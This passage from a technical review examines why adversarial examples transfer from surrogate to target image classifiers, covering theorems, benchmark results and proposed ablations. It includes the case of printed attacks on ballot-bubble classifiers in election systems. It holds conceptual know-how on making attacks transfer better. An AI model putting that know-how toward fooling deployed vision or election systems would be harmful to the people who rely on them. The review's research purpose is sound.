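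If an attacker uses one of these models as a surrogate, the attack always succeeds on that model and never on the other, even though a white-box attack on the other model would work just as well.

We can build a target like this for any surrogate and any finite test set by modifying the nearest-class target. For each test image, we pick a point within ε that is neither a clean image nor one of the attacker's adversarial examples. We then make the target misclassify every point in a ball around that point, small enough to exclude all of those images. The target still classifies every clean image correctly, and each image has a perturbation within ε that fools it, but all of the attacker's perturbations fail.

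Trained models can behave like these artificial targets. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested the hypothesis that adversarial examples transfer between any two models that are accurate but not robust. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and adversarial examples with perturbations of Euclidean length 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

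They then changed two centre pixels in every image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. No linear classifier can separate the classes using these two pixels alone, but their product separates them perfectly. When a linear and a quadratic model were trained on these images, the linear model did not use the two pixels and the quadratic model relied on them. Ordinary gradient-based perturbations still fooled the linear model, and changing whether the two signs matched fooled the quadratic one. Neither perturbation worked on the other model.

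One might reply that real attackers use a surrogate much more like the target. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used networks that differed only in their random starting weights. He trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 to attack, and ten more from fresh starts. Each step of his attack did two things at once:

- It raised the attacked network's probability for a chosen wrong class.
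- It lowered the other ten networks' average loss on the true class.

This reverses an ensemble attack by looking for a perturbation that the other networks resist. He then tested the perturbed images on newly trained ResNet18s that were not used in the attack. The table gives the percentage of images that received the target label.

| Budget | Attack | Attacked network | New network |
|---|---|---|---|
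| Max-norm, 8/255 | Projected gradient descent | 99.6 | 52.1 |
| Max-norm, 8/255 | Nakkiran's | 98.6 | 0.8 |
| Euclidean, 2.5 | Projected gradient descent | 99.9 | 82.5 |
| Euclidean, 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3 | 1.7 |

An attacker with only one surrogate could not run this attack and would have no reason to, but it shows that nearly every image has a perturbation that fools one network and not another that is nearly identical. So even if the surrogate and target share an architecture, training data and training procedure, a perturbation δ that fools the surrogate need not fool the target. A transfer theorem must also assume something about how the attacker found δ or about what the two networks learned.

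### What trained networks share

Ordinary attacks do transfer, so trained networks must have something in common that the artificial targets lack. In the best-known account, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can reverse. Networks trained on samples from the same distribution probably learn many of the same features, so a perturbation that reverses them will fool several networks.

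Their main experiment went as follows:

1. Choose a wrong label for each training image.
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network predicts that label.
3. Attach the wrong label to the image, so that to a person it looks mislabelled.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, where random guessing is 10% accurate, the new network was 63.3% accurate when the wrong labels were random and 43.7% accurate when each class always received the same wrong label. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that predict the class in unaltered images.

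*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that robust features had leaked into the version with random labels and could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy. The fixed-label version guards against this because its robust features point to the wrong class.

To connect the result with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on perturbed images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. We would expect this if they shared features with ResNet-50, but the comparison has only five data points. An architecture that is better at picking up faint patterns might also score high on both measures.

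Nakkiran repeated the training experiment with fixed wrong labels. The new network's accuracy on ordinary test images was 23.7% when the training examples came from projected gradient descent and 2.5% when they came from his own attack. So the network learned almost nothing useful from the examples that did not transfer. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, took this as further evidence that transfer depends on shared features, but added that they had never claimed all adversarial examples work through such features.

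Tramèr and colleagues measured the overlap more directly on MNIST and found that its size depends heavily on the models. For two fully connected networks and perturbations of Euclidean length 5, an average of 44 mutually perpendicular directions per image fooled the surrogate, and 25 of these also fooled the target. For two convolutional networks, the averages were 15 and 2.

The premise that two models were trained on similar data is too weak for a transfer theorem. Engstrom and colleagues point out that some architectures may be unable to learn a useful pattern that others learn. In the centre-pixel experiment, for example, the data were the same, but the linear model could not use the feature that the quadratic model used.

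Tramèr and colleagues do prove one theorem in which the data supply much of the premise. Their perturbation needs no surrogate. It shifts each image towards the other class along the difference between the two class averages. The theorem says that the shift fools a target with non-zero probability if two conditions hold:

- The weights of the target's last layer point roughly along the difference between the class averages in its hidden features.
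- The hidden features carry the shift over roughly unchanged, apart from scale.

For 3s against 7s, every linear or quadratic model that violated the first condition was inaccurate, so accuracy on clean images is enough to show that a linear or quadratic model meets that condition. A shift of Euclidean length 4 cut the linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, the quadratic model's from 99.3% to 51%, and a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network violated the second condition, and its accuracy fell only from 99.9% to 76%. "Non-zero probability" is a very weak guarantee compared with these results, but an attacker can partly investigate the premise.

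### A shared flaw in the geometry

Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, make the common ground between the models explicit. They assume that natural images lie on a thin, possibly curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values. For two classes A and B, each model gives a point z the score

b(z) · m(z), with b(z) = [d_B(z) − d_A(z)] / [d_B(z) + d_A(z)] and m(z) = [r − h(z)] / [r + h(z)]

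A positive score means class A. Here d_A and d_B are the distances to the regions the model has learned for classes A and B, h(z) is the distance from z to the surface, and r is a fixed radius smaller than the budget. The factor b is the nearest-class classifier again, so on its own it would resist every small perturbation. The factor m is 1 on the surface, 0 at distance r and negative beyond that, so pushing an image more than r off the surface reverses the prediction.

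If the surrogate and the target have the same m, the surrogate's adversarial examples transfer. Take an image that lies in one of the surrogate's learned regions.

1. The class regions are at least 2ε apart, so a perturbation within the budget does not change the sign of the surrogate's b.
2. If the surrogate's prediction changes, m must have become negative.
3. The target has the same m, and its own b has not changed sign either, so its prediction changes too.

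This does not depend on the surrogate's accuracy. Even if the surrogate swapped the two classes, its adversarial examples would still transfer. Chen and Liu use this to explain an earlier observation that inaccurate surrogates can produce transferable examples.

They also prove the opposite for a different kind of flaw. If each model builds its m around its own learned regions, and the target is accurate, then under some conditions on the image none of the surrogate's adversarial examples transfer. Whether transfer is complete or absent therefore depends on the premise about m.

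Chen and Liu explain low transfer rates by the curvature of the surface. If the surface is nearly flat around an image, a perpendicular step longer than r takes the image far enough away to flip the prediction. If the surface folds back, moving away from one sheet brings the image closer to the next, and every point within the budget may be within r of the surface. In that case the target has no adversarial examples at that image, so no attack can succeed there. They prove that adversarial examples exist everywhere if r is smaller than a constant that measures how tightly the surface bends.

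This can't be the main reason for low transfer rates. If an image had no adversarial examples for the target, white-box attacks on the target would fail too, and white-box attacks on ordinary networks succeed almost every time. Low transfer despite near-perfect white-box success better fits the other half of their theory, in which each model has its own flaws.

The theorem also weakens when Chen and Liu replace their classifiers with ReLU networks that approximate them to within 0.1. It then guarantees only that the product of the target's scores on the clean and perturbed images is at most 0.26, which does not guarantee a changed label because that requires a negative product. To support the model, they trained a two-layer network on two clouds of points on a plane in three dimensions and checked that its score fell as points moved off the plane. This experiment does not test whether two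 networks share the same m.

### Inputs and internal representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that the surrogate and the target compute exactly the same function. The surrogate's output is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a hidden representation with H entries and w is a vector of weights. The target has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q cancels, so the two networks give the same output for every image.

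An attack on the input therefore transfers perfectly, but an attack on the representation, which adds a vector v directly to the hidden layer, does not. It changes the surrogate's output by w · v and the target's by w · Qv. The attacker's best choice of v points along w, and the ratio of the target's change to the surrogate's is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation, this ratio has mean 0 and variance 1/H, and the attack pushes the target's output in the wrong direction half the time. With H = 512, the ratio's typical magnitude is about 0.04, and the chance that it exceeds 0.2 is below 1 in 10,000.

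An attack that perturbs the representation directly relies on the hidden coordinates, which can differ between two networks even when their outputs are always the same. Feature-level attacks that choose an objective on a hidden layer but still change the image would transfer perfectly between such networks, because the networks give the same output for every image.

Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. They optimised one perturbation to push 20 images of the same class towards a fixed wrong class. Input perturbations worked about as well on other networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly worse. Hidden-layer perturbations rarely transferred, except occasionally at the first layer, and using up to seven surrogates did not help.

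The perturbation limits ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit is about four times 16/255. At that size the CIFAR-10 classes are no longer 2ε apart, so the experiment provides little evidence about faint perturbations. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. The theorem shows that functional agreement is enough for input attacks to transfer, but an attacker who sees only the surrogate can't establish that agreement.

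### The premises side by side

The table lists the main theorems about transfer and what each assumes about the target. The last column shows whether an attacker who has only the surrogate could check that assumption.

| Result | Quantity bounded | Direction | Premise about the target | Could the attacker check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear approximation with a smoothness allowance | Rise in the target's loss | Lower | Smooth loss, gradient aligned with the surrogate's | No |
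| *TRS*, guarantee | Probability of transfer | Lower | Smooth loss, gradients aligned on every input | No |
| *TRS*, limit | Probability of transfer | Upper | Smooth loss, capped gradient norm, limited alignment | No |
| Fan and colleagues | Average squared transfer gap | Upper | Gradient that does not oppose the surrogate's at the adversarial example | No |
| *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* | Average target loss near the example | Lower | Loss close to the surrogate's throughout the neighbourhood | No |
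| Qiu and colleagues | Transfer gap | Upper | Derivatives close to the surrogate's around the clean image | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | Average risk over targets | Upper | Small discrepancy between targets and surrogates | No |
| Chen, Feng and colleagues | Difference in output between an altered input and altered weights | Upper | The surrogate's architecture with slightly different weights | No, only simulate it |
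| Wang, Ren and colleagues | Interactions on the surrogate | Comparison between attacks | None, so nothing follows about the target | – |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Probability that the class-average shift fools the target | Lower, above zero | Last-layer weights and hidden features that preserve the shift | Partly, from the data |
| Chen and Liu | Transfer of each successful example | Guaranteed | The same m as the surrogate | No |
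| Gupta and colleagues | Change in the target's output | Equality | The same function as the surrogate | No |

Listing a premise in the table does not mean the proof is correct. The theorem of Fan and colleagues fails even with its hidden alignment premise, and the guarantee in *TRS* is vacuous for two identical models in both its targeted and untargeted versions.

The direction of a bound matters as much as its premise, because lowering an upper bound on the failure rate need not lower the failure rate itself. Several papers try to improve an attack by minimising the part of an upper bound that the attacker controls. Suppose a theorem bounds the target failure rate above by the sum of the surrogate failure rate, a sharpness penalty and a discrepancy between the models. Attack A has a surrogate failure rate of 10%, a penalty of 20 points and a discrepancy of 40 points, so its bound is 70%,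 and it fails on the target for 30% of images. Attack B has the same discrepancy but lowers the surrogate failure rate to 5% and the penalty to 5 points. Its bound drops to 50%, yet it may fail on the target for 45% of images, which is worse than attack A and still within the bound.

The attacker can be sure that B beats A only if B's bound is below A's actual failure rate of 30%. The discrepancy alone is 40 points, and changing the surrogate loss or the sharpness penalty does not reduce it.

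## How measured transfer rates compare with the theory

An attacker can't check most of the premises in that table, but researchers have the target models and can test the theories' predictions. The best evidence comes from benchmarks in which one group runs many attacks under the same settings. The original papers are weaker evidence, because whoever proposes an attack also chooses the baselines and how to tune them.

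### Attacks under equal settings

In their February 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on a ResNet50 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, using ten steps and momentum by default. The table shows the attacks' average transfer rates (%) on three other convolutional networks and on four vision transformers.

| Attack | What it changes | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
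|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterated | Nothing | 29.3 | 12.3 |
| Momentum | Accumulates gradients | 49.6 | 22.8 |
| Interaction penalty | Penalises cooperation between pixels | 49.7 | 23.4 |
| GNP | Penalises the gradient norm | 59.5 | 30.1 |
| Variance tuning | Averages gradients over neighbouring points | 65.0 | 46.7 |
| RAP | Raises the lowest loss nearby | 78.9 | 43.1 |
| Gradient relevance | Averages over neighbours and damps unstable pixels | 83.3 | 63.0 |
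| PGN | Penalises the gradient norm and averages over neighbours | 86.8 | 67.3 |
| Blackbox feature-driven | Attacks a hidden layer | 90.4 | 73.5 |
| Maximin expected flatness | Raises the worst patch nearby | 93.6 | 81.6 |
| Operator perturbation | Applies random transformations and perturbations | 98.7 | 94.8 |

Attacks that look for flat regions transfer well here, as the flatness argument predicts. But four of the rows roughly separate the effect of the flatness penalty from that of averaging. Momentum uses neither, GNP uses only the penalty, gradient relevance uses only averaging, and PGN uses both. On the transformers, the penalty alone adds 7 points to momentum and averaging alone adds 40. Adding the penalty to averaging gains another 4. The four attacks also differ in other details, such as how they choose neighbours, but the comparison suggests that most of PGN's gain comes from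 averaging.

The interaction theory fares worse, since its penalty adds almost nothing to momentum, as the section on interactions noted.

None of the theorems predicts how large these gains should be. Their bounds contain quantities that the benchmarks did not measure, such as the largest loss difference between two models near the adversarial example.

The ranking of attacks also changes between benchmarks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) ran 12 attacks for 40 steps and tested them on 18 targets. From ResNet50 to DenseNet121, the interaction penalty had a transfer rate of 77.2% and momentum 67.1%. These rates count only images that fooled the surrogate, and the penalty fooled it on just 92.8% of images. The penalty therefore fooled both networks on 71.7% of images, which cuts its lead from ten points to less than five. Variance tuning scored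 63.0%, below momentum, but it ranks well above momentum in the 2026 benchmark.

### Baselines with the same computation

The section on interactions ended its discussion of the penalty by asking for a comparison with an attack that only averages the loss over partial perturbations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, had in effect run one. Their benchmark, TA-Bench, compares three attacks with baselines that use the same kind of random alteration and the same number of gradients per step:

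- For the interaction penalty, the baseline drops random patches of the perturbation and averages the gradients.
- For variance tuning, it adds uniform noise and averages.
- For an attack that uses integrated gradients (gradients averaged along a path between two images), it scales the image, adds noise and averages.

Each baseline transferred better on average than the attack it was built to test. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that the averaging probably accounts for most of the improvement in transfer.

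We can see why from the formula for variance tuning. The attack defines the "variance" V as the average gradient over neighbouring points minus the gradient at the current point, and adds V to the current gradient. In Wang and colleagues' published version, V and the current gradient are computed at the same point, so the current gradient cancels and only the neighbourhood average is left.

TA-Bench also tested whether gains remain when the baseline attack is stronger. It searched combinations of known techniques and chose one that adds noise, drops patches, resizes, shifts the image and uses a form of momentum. This attack still computes only one gradient per step. With 100 steps and a budget of 8/255, it left the targets with an average accuracy of 42.4% across ten surrogates, compared with 91.6% under the plain attack. Switching among three momentum variants changed the result by only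 0.04 points.

The next table gives the average accuracy (%) of nine targets when the surrogate is a ResNet50. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Change to the attack or the surrogate | Added to the plain attack | Added to the strong combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 35.7 |
| Feature-importance-aware loss | 68.5 | 38.2 |
| Neuron-attribution loss on a hidden layer | 70.3 | 38.0 |
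| More gradient through skip connections | 72.6 | 32.0 |
| Adversarially trained surrogate | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| Several networks from one high-learning-rate training run | 74.8 | 31.8 |
| Surrogates sampled from an approximate Bayesian posterior | 63.4 | 27.1 |

Both hidden-layer losses raised the plain attack's transfer rate by at least 17 points and slightly lowered the strong attack's. The adversarially trained surrogate raised the plain attack's rate the most and lowered the strong attack's the most. The argument in the section on gradient alignment could explain this. If random transformations already smooth the surrogate's gradient, adversarial training adds little smoothness and still reduces alignment somewhat. TA-Bench did not measure smoothness or alignment, so this explanation is a guess.

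An attack can therefore beat a weak baseline for reasons unrelated to its theory. The 2023 results also do not support the idea that a better objective helps regardless of what else the attacker does.

### Transformers and targeted attacks

The ordinary attacks in the first table transfer about half as often to transformers as to other convolutional networks. The flatness and interaction arguments don't predict this, since they concern the surrogate and don't consider the target's architecture. The alignment account could predict it if a ResNet50's gradients align less well with a transformer's, but the benchmarks don't report the cosine similarity between gradients needed to check this.

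The drop depends on the attack as well as on the two kinds of network. In the 2023 tests by Yu and colleagues, no attack crafted on ResNet50 fooled ViT-B/16 more than 13.4% of the time. In the 2026 benchmark, operator perturbation fooled a ViT on 90.6% of images. So convolutional networks and transformers share enough for transfer to succeed, but the weaker attacks don't exploit what they share.

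Transfer between the two kinds of network also depends on the direction. Yu and colleagues found that adversarial examples made with momentum on ResNet50 fooled ViT-B/16 6.2% of the time, while those made on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet50 21.6% of the time. The cosine between two gradients is the same whichever network is the surrogate, so alignment at the clean image can't explain the difference. The first-order formula could still explain it through the length of the target's gradient, if ResNet50's loss is steeper, or through the different paths the two attacks take.

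Targeted transfer rates are much lower than untargeted ones. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the logit loss averaged 14.6% on the seven ordinary targets, while momentum reached 34.3% when any wrong label counted as success. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, since every perturbation that produces the wanted label also produces a wrong label. The targeted rate for a given set of images therefore can't exceed the untargeted one. How much lower it is depends on how often two networks agree on which wrong class an image resembles, and none of the bounds accounts for that.

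Targeted transfer has improved too. An attack that learns which image transformations to combine at each step averaged 77.6% on the same seven targets. Although it was designed for untargeted attacks, it beat every specialised method in the benchmark.

### What else changes the rates

Transfer rates varied with the surrogate in *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov et al., 2026), which ran the same attacks from three surrogates. The blackbox feature-driven attack fooled ViT-B/16 on 66.6% of images from ResNet152, 49.5% from ResNet50 and 30.4% from VGG16. The ranking of attacks also changed. Of two hidden-layer attacks, P2FA beat ILPD by 9 points on average from ResNet50 but trailed it by 12 from VGG16.

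Transfer rates can differ even between surrogates with the same architecture. TA-Bench ran one attack designed for transformers on three that differed only in their training, and the resulting adversarial examples reduced the targets' average accuracy to 18.6%, 24.7% and 35.9%. Wang and colleagues warn that a popular software library has replaced its ResNet weights with more robust ones, so two papers that both attack "ResNet50" may not be attacking the same network.

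In *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), almost all untargeted attacks had transfer rates near 100% on ordinary networks with a perturbation budget of 16/255, but some fell below 60% when the budget was halved to 8/255. Differences between attacks disappear at high rates, so comparisons at such rates provide little evidence for or against any theory.

Attacks can also differ in how they enforce the perturbation budget. Shaar and colleagues optimise the input to an image decoder and penalise pixel changes above 16/255 but still allow them, whereas the usual attacks clip every change to the limit. Their attack beat the best baseline by 13.7 points on transformers with a ResNet50 surrogate. Some of that gain could come from pixels that exceed the limit.

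Suya and colleagues ran a targeted attack that combines momentum with random resizing. Its success on DenseNet201 rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when they ran it for enough steps. They could not tell from the surrogate when to stop, because success there reached 100% almost at once, well before transfer peaked. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, the transfer rate of another attack peaked after about ten steps while the surrogate loss kept rising, which is a direct observation of the growing transfer gap described in the first section.

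Attacks that take the same number of steps can require very different amounts of computation. PGN and momentum both take ten steps, but PGN needs 40 times as many gradients. Shaar and colleagues used 150 steps with four random transformations each, or 600 gradients, and left the baselines at their recommended settings. Suya and colleagues found one attack slightly ahead of another after 100 steps. When both had the same running time, the other won because it was nearly twice as fast and could take more steps.

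Li, Guo and colleagues tuned each attack on 500 separate images, but against the same networks they later attacked. To check whether this inflated the results, they added 15 targets they had not used for tuning. Their conclusions held, except that a different attack ranked first.

**Clean errors.** Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, including any that the target gets wrong without an attack. Their adversarially trained target "falls for" 39.7% of images under the plain attack, 40.6% under momentum and 49.0% under PGN. No untargeted attack scores below 38.4%, so most of these successes are probably errors that the network makes anyway. Suppose it misclassifies 38% of the clean images. Removing those gives

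(39.7 − 38) / 62 = 2.7% for the plain attack

(40.6 − 38) / 62 = 4.2% for momentum

(49.0 − 38) / 62 = 17.7% for PGN

PGN then transfers about four times as often as momentum, whereas its published rate is only a fifth higher. TA-Bench avoids the problem by using 5,000 images that every main target classifies correctly. However, images that all ten networks classify correctly are probably easier than average and harder to attack.

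*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a systematic evaluation, and its 2025 version tests 23 attacks against 11 defences, including Google's commercial image-recognition service.

### Testing a theorem separately from its attack

When a paper proves a theorem and derives an attack from it, the attack's better transfer is weak evidence for the theorem, because the attack would probably have transferred better anyway. Most modified attacks beat a plain baseline, and researchers rarely publish the ones that don't.

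A higher transfer rate is only weak evidence that an attack works for the reason its theorem gives. As a rough illustration, suppose we give the theorem a 30% chance of being the reason. Suppose also that the attack improves transfer with probability 0.9 if the theorem is the reason, and 0.7 if it isn't, because the attack also averages gradients or uses more computation. Seeing an improvement then raises the 30% only to about 36%.

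A good ablation would make the rival explanations predict different results. PGN lends itself to this, because half of its gradients come from points a short way downhill from its random neighbours. The flatness argument is about that direction, so an experimenter could compare three versions of the attack:

1. The second gradient comes from a point downhill, as in PGN.
2. The second gradient comes from a point the same distance away in a random direction.
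3. The second gradient comes from a point the same distance uphill.

All three versions use the same neighbours, momentum, budget and number of gradients. If the penalty matters, the first should transfer best and the third should transfer worst. If averaging explains the gain, all three should transfer about equally well.

The experimenter should also record the surrogate loss, the target loss, the sharpness around the final example and the gradient cosine along the path. Among examples with the same surrogate loss, the flatter ones should have smaller transfer gaps. Choosing the penalty weight on one set of targets and reporting results on another would remove the tuning problem. The experimenter has the targets and so can compute both sides of the bound. If the gap is 2 and the bound is 100, the theorem may be true, but it doesn't explain the gap.

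Two studies come closest to testing a mechanism. Zhang, Hu and colleagues correlated alignment and smoothness with transfer across surrogates on CIFAR-10, and Wang, Ren and colleagues correlated interactions with transfer across attack settings. Neither study compared rival explanations while holding the gradient computations fixed.

### More surrogates

An ensemble attack is one place where the alignment account makes a simple prediction. Suppose the surrogates' gradients all have the same length, a cosine of c with the target's gradient and a cosine of ρ with one another. The average of N such gradients then has a cosine with the target's gradient of

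c · √(N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

With c = ρ = 0.1, this is 0.10 for one surrogate, 0.18 for four and 0.25 for sixteen, and it never exceeds 0.32. So transfer should improve quickly at first and then level off as surrogates are added. If the surrogates are nearly the same network, ρ is near 1 and adding more of them barely helps.

The data from Wang and colleagues fit the first part. Examples made with momentum on four convolutional networks at once fooled the four transformers 54.4% of the time on average, compared with 22.8% for examples made on ResNet50 alone. A method that needs less computation, which makes variants of one network by randomly altering its skip connections and dropping activations, reached 18.2% on ViT, compared with 14.5% for ordinary momentum and 32.2% for the four separate networks. But results for only one and four surrogates can't show where the transfer rate levels off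 as more are added.

More elaborate ways of combining the four networks hardly helped. Three methods that adjust the weights of the surrogates or reduce the variance of their gradients scored 54.1%, 54.2% and 55.3% on the transformers, against 54.4% for the plain ensemble. The Common Weakness Attack, which explicitly seeks flat regions and similar gradients across surrogates, scored 39.7%. These results don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive methods outperform simple averaging.

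In the targeted test, plain averaging produced the target label at least 98.9% of the time on three of its four surrogates, but only 40.4% of the time on the fourth, VGG16, and 0.6% of the time on the transformers. This may be because the original ensemble attack averages predicted probabilities. Its gradient gives surrogate i a weight proportional to p_i(1 − p_i), where p_i is the probability of the target class, so a surrogate at 0.0001 has the same weight as one at 0.9999. Averaging the losses instead would give the first surrogate about 10,000 times as much weight as the second.

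### Ballot classifiers

Nearly all of these results come from photographs. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, studied a much simpler task, deciding whether a bubble on a ballot is blank or filled. They trained eight classifiers, from a linear model with 2,005 parameters to a transformer with 57 million, on small greyscale images. All were more than 97% accurate.

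Acharya and colleagues used an attack that needs only the labels a classifier returns, so it follows no surrogate gradient. For each of eight classifiers, they printed 500 adversarial examples with a budget of 16/255, scanned them and tested them on the other seven. No images transferred for 10 of the 56 pairs. Examples made on ProtoPNet-VGG16, a network that explains its decisions by comparing image parts, fooled a ResNet20 on three of the 500 ballots (0.6%). Acharya and colleagues stress this pair because the ResNet20 had resisted every printed attack of this kind aimed at it directly, but three ballots are weak evidence that the two networks share a weakness.

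At the other extreme, examples made on the linear model fooled the transformer 40.8% of the time, and the transformer's examples fooled the linear model 24.2% of the time. High accuracy on the same data is therefore a poor predictor of whether two classifiers share adversarial examples.

One target misclassified exactly half of the images from every other classifier. Each set contained 250 blank and 250 filled bubbles, so a network that gave every image the same label would also get exactly half wrong. The result probably reflects a fault in that network or in the test, and the pairs with that network as the target don't measure transfer.

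A second experiment did use surrogate gradients. For each target, the researchers trained a small network on about 32,000 labels obtained by querying that target, and then attacked the copy. Under the max-norm budget of 16/255, the ResNet20's accuracy fell to 50% on digital images but was 100% on printed ones. An attack that limits the sum of all pixel changes reversed the pattern, with accuracy of 93.8% on digital images and 60.4% on printed ones. The transfer theorems all assume that the target receives exactly x + δ. Printing and scanning alter the image before it reaches the target, so that assumption fails regardless of the target's loss surface.
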